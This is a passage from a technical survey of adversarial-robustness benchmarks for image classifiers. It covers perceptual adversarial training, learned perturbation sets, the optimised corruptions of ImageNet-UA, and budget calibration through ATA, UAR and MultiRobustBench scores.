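The choice of network for the distance can matter even more. The researchers attacked one of their own trained classifiers, measuring distance either with AlexNet or with the classifier itself. They halved the budget for the classifier's own distance because its values run about half as large. The Lagrangian attack left at most 4.2% accuracy with AlexNet's distance and at least 39.6% with the classifier's own. A plausible reason is that changing a classifier's answer requires changing its internal features, which uses up the budget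 when those features define the distance. AlexNet's distance does not directly limit those changes.

### Training within the LPIPS budget

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the two nested steps of Mądry and colleagues, but the inner step looks for the highest loss $L$ among all images $\tilde x$ within an LPIPS distance of ε from the clean image $x$. This search is difficult because the images within the budget form an irregular shape, and there is no quick way to bring a stray image back inside. The training attack therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Starting from the clean image plus a little noise, it raises

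$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with distance beyond it. During the attack, λ rises from 1 to 10 and the steps shrink to a tenth of their original size. The image can therefore move freely at first and is then pushed back towards the budget.

Some training images still end up outside the budget. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way with a budget of 0.5 resisted all of the paper's non-LPIPS test attacks on 21.9% of images. When the researchers forced every training image back inside the budget, the figure fell to 5.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from distortions larger than the stated limit.

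On the 100-class version of ImageNet, the best perceptually trained network resisted all five such attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 adversarial training. It correctly labelled 72.6% of clean images, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. Kaufmann and colleagues later tested perceptual training on ImageNet-UA.

The paper also reports that the perceptually trained network is more robust to the random corruptions of ImageNet-C, with a Relative mCE of 37 against 55 for the ordinary network. But Relative mCE measures only how much corruption raises a network's error above its clean error, as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet. The perceptually trained network has a clean error of 27.4%, and the ordinary one 10.9%. For the difference in Relative mCE to make up this gap of 16.5 points, corruptions would have to raise AlexNet's error by roughly 16.5/0.18, or about 92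 points, on average. That is hardly possible, so the perceptually trained network almost certainly mislabels more corrupted images overall, even though corruption reduces its accuracy less.

A small LPIPS budget also excludes heavy fog and most of the other distortions in a suite like ImageNet-C. Raising the budget ε enough to include them would allow other changes of the same LPIPS size, and some of those might make the original label wrong.

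### Learning the set of distortions from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, avoid choosing a general measure of similarity. They collect pairs of clean and distorted images and train a generator $g$ to reproduce the distortions. The generator takes a clean image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, and produces a distorted version of $x$. Different codes produce different distortions, so the allowed set is

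$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This is also a norm ball, but in the space of codes instead of pixels. A small move in that space may turn a clear picture foggy, which would be a very large change in pixel values.

Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. An encoder receives both images of a pair and estimates which codes could describe the distortion. A prior network receives only the clean image and estimates which codes are likely in general. A decoder, the generator $g$, rebuilds the distorted image from the clean one and a code. For a distorted image $\tilde x$, training maximises

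$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures the gap between the code distributions given by the encoder ($q$) and the prior network ($p$), and penalises the encoder for using codes that the prior network makes unlikely. As a result, the codes of real distortions tend to lie near the centre of the ball. The prior network sets the ball's position and scale for each clean image.

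A designer can now use data to set the radius ε, by encoding pairs that were not used in training, measuring how far each code lies from the centre and picking an ε that covers them. This makes the choice more concrete, but the designer must still decide whether to cover every code. Suppose five codes lie at distances of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 7.5 (invented figures). A radius of 7.5 covers all five but also admits many codes unlike any of the examples, while a radius of 3.0 excludes one distortion that really occurred.

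Wong and Kolter prove that good training makes a limited radius sufficient. Let $r$ be the radius that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard bell-curve distribution in as many dimensions as the code has numbers, and let $K_i$ limit the gap between encoder and prior in dimension $i$. Then some code within

$$\varepsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

rebuilds the distorted image to within a squared error that depends on how well the decoder was trained. The constant $B$ depends on the $K_i$, and as training approaches its theoretical optimum, ε approaches $r$ and the error approaches zero. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may not reach this limit.

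The radius is meaningful only for its own generator. A ball needs a radius of about 4.3 to contain 95% of a standard normal distribution in 10 dimensions, and about 11.2 in 100 dimensions. The same ε could therefore cover nearly all the examples for one generator and almost none for another. The guarantee also concerns squared error, which can be small even when a rebuilt image has lost visible detail.

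Wong and Kolter propose checking that a learned set contains a close copy of each real distortion and that images drawn from it at random resemble real distortions. For a set learned from the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error was 0.005 for the closest copies and 0.029 for random draws. Adversarial training on this set improved accuracy on the kinds of corruption used to learn it and on other kinds.

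The severity of a learned set comes from its examples. If the pairs come from CIFAR-10-C, the generator learns the strengths that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, and the radius expresses their choice in different units. Wong and Kolter also learned a set from photographs of the same scenes under different lighting, where the range of strengths came from real lamps and rooms. Such pairs are harder to collect. For fog or snow, someone would have to photograph the same scene with and without the fog or snow, and with nothing else changed.

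## Corruptions optimised against the classifier

ImageNet-C puts snow in the same places in an image whichever classifier is being tested. An attacker who knew the classifier could do more damage by choosing which flakes to brighten in each image. ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, is a suite of such attacks. A program still produces snow, warping or compression artefacts, but it adjusts the details for each image and classifier until the classifier fails or the search runs out of steps.

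### Searching over a corruption's variables

Each attack is a function $A$ that takes a clean image $x$ and a list of numbers $\delta$, called latent variables, and returns the distorted image $A(x,\delta)$. For snow, $\delta$ contains the intensities of the snowflakes. For JPEG, it contains changes to the compressed coefficients. A randomly drawn $\delta$ gives an ordinary random corruption. The worst-case version uses

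$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,A(x,\delta),y\big),$$

where $L$ is again the classifier's loss and $p$ is 2 or ∞, depending on the attack. (The published formula has a minimum here, which must be a slip, since the attack needs a high loss.)

The budget ε limits the size of $\delta$, as it does for the codes in Wong and Kolter's learned sets, but does not directly limit the change in pixel values. Budgets for different attacks again have different units. For example, the medium budget is 15 for the snow attack and 0.05 for the wood attack.

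Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as it did for norm balls, except that it starts from a random $\delta$ and updates $\delta$ instead of the pixels. It therefore needs the gradient $\nabla_\delta L(\theta,A(x,\delta),y)$. By the chain rule, this gradient combines how the loss changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with each latent variable. The second of these exists only if $A$ is differentiable, which roughly means that the image changes smoothly as $\delta$ changes. The core attacks take 80 to 100 steps and have full access to the classifier's parameters. The suite's rules forbid defences that block the gradient.

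### Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Wood

Elastic warps the image using a field $V$ of latent variables, which gives a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each of the 224 × 224 pixels. The program smooths the field with a Gaussian filter so that neighbouring pixels move together. It then fills each position $(i,j)$ of the new image with the original colour at $(i,j)+V(i,j)$. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The value changes smoothly with the displacement, so PGD can compute which way to shift each part of the image.

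The JPEG attack changes an image's JPEG encoding. JPEG splits the image into small patches, describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns with one coefficient for the strength of each pattern, and rounds the coefficients. The attack changes each encoded coefficient by at most ε (3/255 at the medium budget) and converts the result back to pixels. Changing one coefficient alters a whole patch. Rounding would normally stop the search for changes that fool the classifier, because a tiny change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use a differentiable version of rounding, adapted from Shin and Song.

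Snow begins as a grid of numbers, nearly all zero. The few non-zero entries mark the flakes, and a filter spreads each one into a visible shape before the program adds the snow to the photograph. PGD adjusts only the non-zero entries, so it can make a flake brighter or fainter but can't create one in an empty spot. The L2 budget forces a trade-off between the size of the entries and their number. A budget of 15 allows 225 entries of size 1 or 900 of size 0.5, since the squares add up to 15² in both cases.

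Wood overlays the image with a pattern like tree rings. The pattern comes from the function $\sin\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ give the position relative to the centre. Its value depends only on the distance from the centre, so it forms rings. The latent variables change the inputs to the sine function, each by at most ε, which bends and shifts the rings. PGD searches for the arrangement of rings that most increases the classifier's loss.

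The other four core attacks are:

- Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with striped noise and optimises the sparse grid of points from which the stripes grow.
- Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the image, then optimises their colours and the brightness of their borders.
- Pixel divides the image into square blocks and optimises how far each block fades into its average colour.

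### From six test attacks to nineteen

The 2020 version of ImageNet-UA had six test attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. By October 2023 the suite had nineteen attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues count all of them except Elastic as new. The suite no longer included L1, the only plain norm-bounded attack of the original six, and Fog had moved from the main test to a group of eleven extra attacks. These extra attacks are meant for tuning a defence or evaluating it more fully, much like the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C.

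Some of the extra attacks imitate familiar damage, such as motion blur. Others are artificial. Whirlpool twists the image around several points, Klotski slides blocks of it around, and Polkadot adds coloured circles and optimises their size. Edge and Prison are close to norm-bounded attacks because they change pixel values directly, but Edge does so only along the outlines of objects and Prison only inside a set of grey bars. Mix blends the photograph with one from another class, and it is the attack most likely to make the original label wrong, because a strong blend shows two objects.

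The goal of the attacks also changed. In the 2020 version, each attack tried to make the classifier output one randomly chosen wrong label, whereas in the 2023 version any wrong label counts as a success. The newer goal is easier to reach, so accuracies from the two versions are not comparable, even for attacks with the same name.

### What optimisation adds

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 55.2% of images correctly when $\delta$ is random and 1.6% when PGD has optimised it, averaged over the eight core attacks at the medium budget. The drop varies by attack. In the following table, the random figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, on which the network's clean accuracy is 75.2%.

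| Attack | Accuracy, random δ | Accuracy, optimised δ |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Random snow at this strength is almost harmless, so the optimisation causes nearly all of the damage. With Kaleidoscope, random polygons alone reduce accuracy to 6.3%, so the search can lower it only a little further. A poor score on Kaleidoscope therefore mainly reflects an average-case weakness to polygons. Part of the reason is that ε limits only what PGD can adjust. Kaleidoscope's polygons and Glitch's grey are in the picture before the search begins, and a smaller budget would not remove them.

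Optimising the corruptions also changes which models rank highest. The next table compares six versions of ResNet-50. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are forms of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered or blended images. The last two networks had adversarial training.

| ResNet-50 trained with | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, random δ | Accuracy, optimised δ |
|---|---|---|---|
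| Clean images | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 attacks, ε = 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The augmented networks lead on random distortions and the adversarially trained ones on optimised distortions. The paper's main text links good performance on ImageNet-C with good performance on the unoptimised attacks, but the caption to these results contradicts this and links it with the optimised ones. The numbers support the main text. Across the six networks, mCE (lower is better) has a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy on unoptimised attacks and +0.82 with accuracy on optimised attacks. Networks that do better on ImageNet-C therefore tend to do better on unoptimised attacks and worse on optimised ones. Both correlations mostly reflect the gap between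 the two adversarially trained networks and the other four. Among those four, each augmented network beats the plain one on all three measures.

The adversarially trained networks are less accurate than the plain network under random distortion (middle column) because their clean accuracies are much lower, at 56.1% (L2) and 54.5% (L∞) compared with 76.1%. Random distortions lower their accuracy by only 13 or 14 points, but lower the plain network's by 21.

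The random starting point hardly affects the results. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds, the average accuracy over the core attacks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the plain ResNet-50 and 0.04 for the L2-trained one.

An attacker who can't obtain the classifier's parameters can still optimise distortions against a different network and hope that they fool the target too. These transferred attacks are far weaker than direct ones but lower accuracy more than random distortions do. Distortions optimised against a ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer to 60.0%, from 69.2% under random distortions. Those optimised against an adversarially trained Swin network lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 56.4% to 37.0%.

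### Gradients and random search

Random search was much less effective than gradient-based search at finding damaging corruptions. Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings per image and kept the most damaging, which left accuracy at 74.1%. Accuracy was 7.2% after the gradient-based search, which needs far fewer steps.

A rough calculation shows why random search does so badly. Elastic has $d$ = 2 × 224 × 224 = 100,352 latent variables. Close to the starting point, a move $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The best move of length ε follows the gradient and gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. A random move of the same length gains nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. The best of 1,000 random moves is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so it achieves only

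$$\frac{3.2}{\sqrt{100{,}352}}\approx 1\%$$

of what the gradient achieves.

The 74.1% figure still needs some caution because the paper does not name the model. It can't be the ordinary ResNet-50 under the same settings, since one random draw already lowers that network's accuracy to about 55%, and the worst of 1,000 draws can't be milder than a single draw. The direction of the result is very plausible, but the size of the gap may depend on a model or settings quite different from those in the other comparisons.

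For distortions with few variables, the advantage is reversed. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers by rotating an image up to 30° and shifting it by roughly 10% of its size, which takes only three numbers. They compared several ways to choose the three numbers for a standard ImageNet network:

| Choice of rotation and shift | Accuracy |
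|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 47.8% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 choices | 31.4% |

Gradient search was hardly better than a single random choice. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they found many small peaks where a gradient method can get stuck. A grid search avoids this problem, and with three variables it can cover the whole range. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts, and that a finer grid of 7,500 choices lowered accuracy only slightly further. Grid search is infeasible with 100,352 variables, because even two values for each would give $2^{100{,}352}$ points.

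### Why earlier attacks did not suit the suite

ImageNet-UA was not the first set of attacks outside norm balls, and Elastic itself is an adaptation. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, had already optimised a displacement for every pixel. Their attack, stAdv, minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\tau L_{\text{flow}}.$$

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a chosen wrong label. The second adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth warps. The constant τ is 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen wrong label at least about 99% of the time for both networks that Xiao and colleagues tested.

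This penalty discourages jagged warping but doesn't limit how far pixels can move. Shifting the whole picture by any distance adds nothing to the penalty, because all neighbouring pixels move equally. The attack may also warp images more heavily for a more resistant classifier, in which case its success rate does not show how the classifier performs at a given strength. The version used for ImageNet-UA replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the displacements, so every classifier is tested on the same range of warps.

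Other attacks generate whole images. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a generator that turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a label into a picture. Their attack looks for a $z$ whose picture should show, say, a 3 but is classified as something else. The search starts at a random $z^0$ and penalises the average of $\max(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,0)$ over all coordinates, which again discourages large moves without forbidding them.

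The attack fooled networks with mathematical guarantees. One came with a proof that no L∞ change of up to 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of the digits. Every generated image fooled this network by construction, but some might not show the intended digit. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label each image, and counted it as a success if the majority saw the intended digit. Overall, 88.8% of the images succeeded, but only 57.3% of those meant to show a 1 did. The proof still holds, because it covers only small changes to existing images, and the attack generates new ones.

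A benchmark meant for many groups and many classifiers can't easily depend on a panel of people for each run or a separate generator for each dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore wanted attacks that need no generator, work on any set of images and have an exact limit on their strength. The attacks also had to be differentiable, because brute-force search takes a lot of computation. A few existing attacks that warp images or alter their colours met these conditions, but they were too similar to show whether a defence works against many kinds of attack. The exact limit doesn't by itself ensure that an image keeps its label, so Kaufmann and colleagues checked separately that people could still recognise the images at the medium budget.

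### Weather does not optimise

Real snow does not depend on the classifier, so one can object that optimised snow measures a danger that exists only where somebody is attacking the system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any process that does not depend on the classifier's parameters produces images from a fixed distribution, which developers can sample and train on, whereas an optimised attack produces different images once the classifier is retrained.

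Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to study the worst case even where there is no attacker. Random tests can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would reveal such a failure with a probability of only

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.1\%.$$

If a determined adversary with full knowledge of the system can't make it fail, chance events of the same kind are very unlikely to.

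This argument depends on how well the search works. The true worst case bounds the damage any input in the allowed set can do, but an attack may not find it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about language models. For example, DINOv2, a large network that had the best score on ImageNet-UA, kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255, but AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced this to 0.0%.

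Raising the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. DINOv2's accuracy probably changed so little because PGD's search failed to find effective perturbations, not because the classifier is robust. Kaufmann and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for L∞ attacks, so DINOv2's score on the core attacks, which also use PGD, may be too high.

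A low worst-case score is harder to apply to ordinary conditions than a high one. ResNet-50 scores 0.1% under optimised snow, which proves that damaging snow patterns exist for nearly every image, but not that they are common. Its score of 74.8% under random snow suggests that they are very rare. For a camera that only has to deal with the weather, the random-snow score is much more informative.

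Still, even without an adversary, a camera may see the same object from many angles, and a single wrong answer may be enough to cause harm. In the experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 47.8% when an image had to be classified correctly under each of ten random rotations and shifts, which were chosen without gradients or any knowledge of the network. If every image had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, only about 1% would have passed all ten. Nearly half did, so the failures must be concentrated in certain images, and even undirected variation is dangerous for those images.

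## Setting attack budgets by the accuracy of adversarially trained models

An ordinary network is a poor reference model for optimised corruptions, because it fails almost at once. The plain ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues tested labelled 0.0% of images correctly under an L∞ attack of 4/255, so its accuracy can't show that a budget of 32/255 is any stronger. The attacked images can mislead as well. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the same L∞ attack, with a budget of 32/255, against several networks, and it distorted the picture more visibly when the network had trained against larger budgets. Presumably the search has little left to gain once a network is confidently wrong, so it leaves much of the budget unused. A designer who saw only the images made against an undefended network would think the budget mild. (Elastic is an exception, since its distortions don't look smaller against undefended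 networks.)

Adversarially trained networks resist for longer, so their accuracy declines gradually as the budget grows.

### Budget ranges of comparable strength

Kang and colleagues used such networks to choose budgets for five types of attack: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and Elastic. They gave each type six or seven budgets, each double the one before, which made 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at a range of budgets and then tested every network against every attack. Two rules fixed the ends of each range:

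- At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unattacked images.
- At the largest budget, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it, or distort the images enough to confuse people.

Comparisons between attacks can mislead when their budget ranges don't correspond. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this in an appendix by removing the small budgets for L1, Elastic and JPEG and the large ones for L∞ and L2. L1 then appears to be a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, but only because its weak settings are missing. Training against other attacks also appears to give almost no protection against Elastic, although the full results show that it helps against weak versions of Elastic.

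Matching the ends of two attacks' budget ranges doesn't ensure that the budgets in between match. Doubling the budget may barely affect accuracy against one attack and halve it against another, so an average over the range still depends on where the budgets lie. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold for any spacing. For example, training against Elastic at budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against Elastic at those budgets but lowered accuracy against all the other attacks, and choosing different budgets within the ranges would not have reversed this. But this restriction rules out summarising a network's robustness in a single number, which researchers need if they want to rank defences.

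### ATA and the choice of six budgets

The 2020 version of ImageNet-UA turned the two rules into a procedure with numerical thresholds. It used ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset, on which an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 87%. For an attack $A$, the steps are:

1. Train a separate ResNet-50 against $A$ at each of many budgets, doubling the budget each time.
2. Test these networks against $A$ at every budget ε and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches. This is the Adversarial Training Accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$.
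3. Set the smallest budget, $\varepsilon_{\min}$, where the accuracy of a network trained against the attack is still within 3 points of 87%.
4. Keep doubling until the accuracy of the trained networks falls below 25% or the images confuse people. This gives the largest budget, $\varepsilon_{\max}$.
5. From the budgets between these ends, keep the six whose ATA values are closest to those of the L∞ attack at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (on the 0-to-255 scale).

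The best network in step 2 is usually one trained at a budget larger than the one being tested. Kaufmann and colleagues drew the size of each training distortion at random between zero and the training budget, so a network with a training budget of 8 was trained on distortions with an average size of only 4. A network with a training budget of 16 may therefore resist a full-strength attack of 8 better.

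The distance in step 5 is the L1 distance between two lists of six accuracies,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\big|\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)-\mathrm{ATA}(L_\infty,2^{k-1})\big|.$$

For Gabor, the doubling runs from 6.25 to 1,600, which gives nine budgets and 84 ways to choose six of them. The procedure keeps 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, and skips 50, 100 and 200. The resulting ATA values, with Fog for comparison, are:

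| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6 | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA, L∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | |
| ATA, Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | |
| Difference from L∞ | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| ATA, Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | |
| Difference from L∞ | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 51.8 | 86.8 |

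Gabor's budgets are a good match. Fog's first four are too, but its last two are far too mild, because a network trained against Fog still labels 64.7% of images correctly at the largest budget. No other available budget would fix this. Since accuracy never came near 25%, the range for Fog must have been limited by the other half of the rule, which ends the range when images become too foggy for people to recognize. The network's high accuracy on such images is surprising. It may have learned to handle this particular kind of fog, it may rely on clues in the background, or the judgement about what people could see may have been too cautious.

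The other attacks' total differences from L∞ fall between those of Gabor and Fog: 27.6 for JPEG, 36.9 for L2, 39.5 for Elastic, 42.4 for L1 and 52.1 for Snow. At each of the first three budgets, every attack is within 4 points of L∞. At the sixth, ATA ranges from 1.1% for JPEG to 64.7% for Fog. The calibration works well for mild attacks and poorly for strong ones. Smaller steps would help with JPEG, whose ATA drops from 72.8% to 34.8% in a single doubling of the budget, but not with Snow or L1, whose ATAs are 41.2% and 36.1% at the end of their ranges.

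On CIFAR-10, where the reference network is a ResNet-56, doubling stops when accuracy falls below 40% instead of 25%, since labels are easier to guess when there are only ten classes. L2 also matches L∞ more closely, differing by 17.5 points in total, about half as much as on ImageNet-100.

### From ATA to UAR

The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a network $M$ against attack $A$ compares its accuracy with ATA at the six chosen budgets:

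$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The formula has the same structure as the Corruption Error in ImageNet-C, except that it divides accuracies instead of errors and uses a strong defence as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret a score near 100 against an unforeseen attack as performance comparable to that of a defence designed with advance knowledge of the attack.

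Here are two invented networks under the Gabor attack:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6 | Sum | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA, Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 | 100 |
| Network P | 80 | 76 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 306 | 82.9 |
| Network Q | 90 | 87 | 84 | 70 | 45 | 14 | 390 | 105.7 |

Network Q scores above 100 because ATA is the best result of one architecture with one training method, and another network can do better. But Q's advantage comes entirely from the four mildest budgets. At the two strongest, its accuracies add up to 59, compared with 59.3 for the reference networks. A more modern architecture could thus exceed 100 mainly by being more accurate on nearly clean images.

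Dividing by ATA corrects for an attack's overall difficulty, but not for a failure to match its budgets to those of other attacks. If a network equaled ATA at the four mildest budgets and got every image wrong at the two strongest, its UAR would be 100 × 309.8/362.8, or 85, against L∞ and 84 against Gabor, but only 71 against Fog. The network fails at the same two budgets for each attack, but it loses more on Fog because the reference networks are more accurate at Fog's two strongest budgets. Low scores against Fog therefore need careful interpretation, though a gap of this kind explains at most 14 or 15 points for such a network.

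mUAR is the average of UAR over the six attacks in the 2020 test:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M),\qquad A\in\{L_1,\text{Elastic},\text{JPEG},\text{Fog},\text{Snow},\text{Gabor}\}.$$

The average gives every attack equal weight, so similar attacks can dominate it. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that UAR scores against different norm-bounded attacks were highly correlated, which is a good reason to include only one of them. But they also found a similar correlation among Fog, Snow and Gabor, and these three make up half of mUAR. (Only seven defences entered into each correlation, so the estimates are rough.)

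The designers of the suite do most of the computation. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one adversarial training run on ImageNet-100 took at least 192 hours of processing time on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, while one evaluation took about an hour. The nine training runs for Gabor would therefore need at least 1,728 hours. Testing a new defence takes only six evaluations per attack, or 36 for mUAR, because the ATA values are already published.

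### How ATA depends on the defence

A stronger reference network would give a higher ATA, and the difference can be large. In the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, a ConvNeXt-base (a newer design than ResNet-50) trained against L∞ attacks of 4/255 kept 58.0% accuracy at that budget on the full ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 kept 38.9% at 4/255 and only 46.8% at 2/255. A ResNet-50 trained at a smaller budget might do better, and the training recipes probably differ in other ways. Still, replacing the reference network could plausibly change the apparent severity of a budget as much as halving the budget does.

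ATA also depends on the attack used for testing, since stronger attacks give a lower and tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. ATA can be too high if the search missed damaging distortions, and too low if nobody trained the best possible defence. We can't tell from the ATA value alone which error is larger.

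Kaufmann and colleagues are not confident that PGD comes close to the worst case for Elastic, Fog, Gabor and Snow, so part of Fog's high ATA may reflect a weak search instead of mild fog. They found that 50 PGD steps gave nearly the same results as 200, and that repeating some of the training with other random seeds changed little, but a better search method could still lower the ATA values. They cite an L∞-trained network that appeared to resist L2 attacks but proved much weaker after a million PGD steps.

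Training can also fail. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues had difficulty training against large L1 and L2 budgets and left those runs out. A failed run would lower ATA and make the attack seem stronger than it is.

Updating ATA as defences improve would change every old UAR, but if ATA stays fixed, scores will drift above 100 and no longer compare a network with the best defence that knows the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend fixed ATA values, even for networks with other architectures, so that everyone's scores are comparable. This is sensible for ranking defences, but the budgets were also set using the old networks. With better networks, accuracy would fall below 25% only at larger budgets, and for more and more attacks the doubling would stop because people could no longer recognise the images. If defences improved enough, human judgement would set the largest budget for every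 attack.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also uses a comparison with specially trained networks, but applies it to many more budgets. Its CIFAR-10 benchmark has nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types are L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, recolouring, two kinds of warping (StAdv and Elastic), two kinds of JPEG attack and an attack within an LPIPS budget. The leaderboard began with 16 defended networks, which required 2,880 evaluations.

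The main score is the competitiveness ratio (CR). For a network $h$ and an attack $P$ at a particular strength, it divides the network's accuracy by the best achievable accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$. The benchmark then reports either the average or the minimum over all attacks:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

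Because the best achievable accuracy is unknown, Dai and colleagues replace it with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly against $P$, averaged over three training runs. This makes $\mathrm{acc}^*$ in effect another version of ATA, with a smaller network and an average in place of the best result. They chose ResNet-18 because it is quick to train, and they point out that using it also lets the score reflect improvements in architecture. The score can exceed 100 for the same reason UAR can.

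Averaging the ratios weights the budgets differently from UAR, which divides the sums. With the Gabor figures above, network P has a UAR of 82.9, but its six ratios average 74.0. Its accuracy at the strongest budget is 5%, about a third of ATA, and this ratio counts as much in the average as the higher ones at mild budgets. The average is therefore more sensitive to strong attacks, but it is unstable when ATA is tiny. ATA for the strongest JPEG budget in ImageNet-UA is 1.1%, so a network with 3.3% accuracy there would have a ratio of 300%, while its UAR would hardly change.

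The highest average CR on the original leaderboard was 67.76, while the highest worst-case CR was 3.30. Since $\mathrm{acc}^*$ can't exceed 100%, a worst-case CR of 3.30 means that some attack reduced the network's accuracy to at most 3.3%. A classifier that labels every image "ship" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10, about three times the best score.

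Dividing by $\mathrm{acc}^*$ also helps to interpret low scores on particular attacks. Even the network that did best against Elastic had a CR of only 38.48 on that attack, averaged over the 20 strengths. A raw accuracy that low might mean only that the warping was severe. A CR that low means that a small network trained against Elastic does much better, so networks can learn to resist the distortion more than these defences did.

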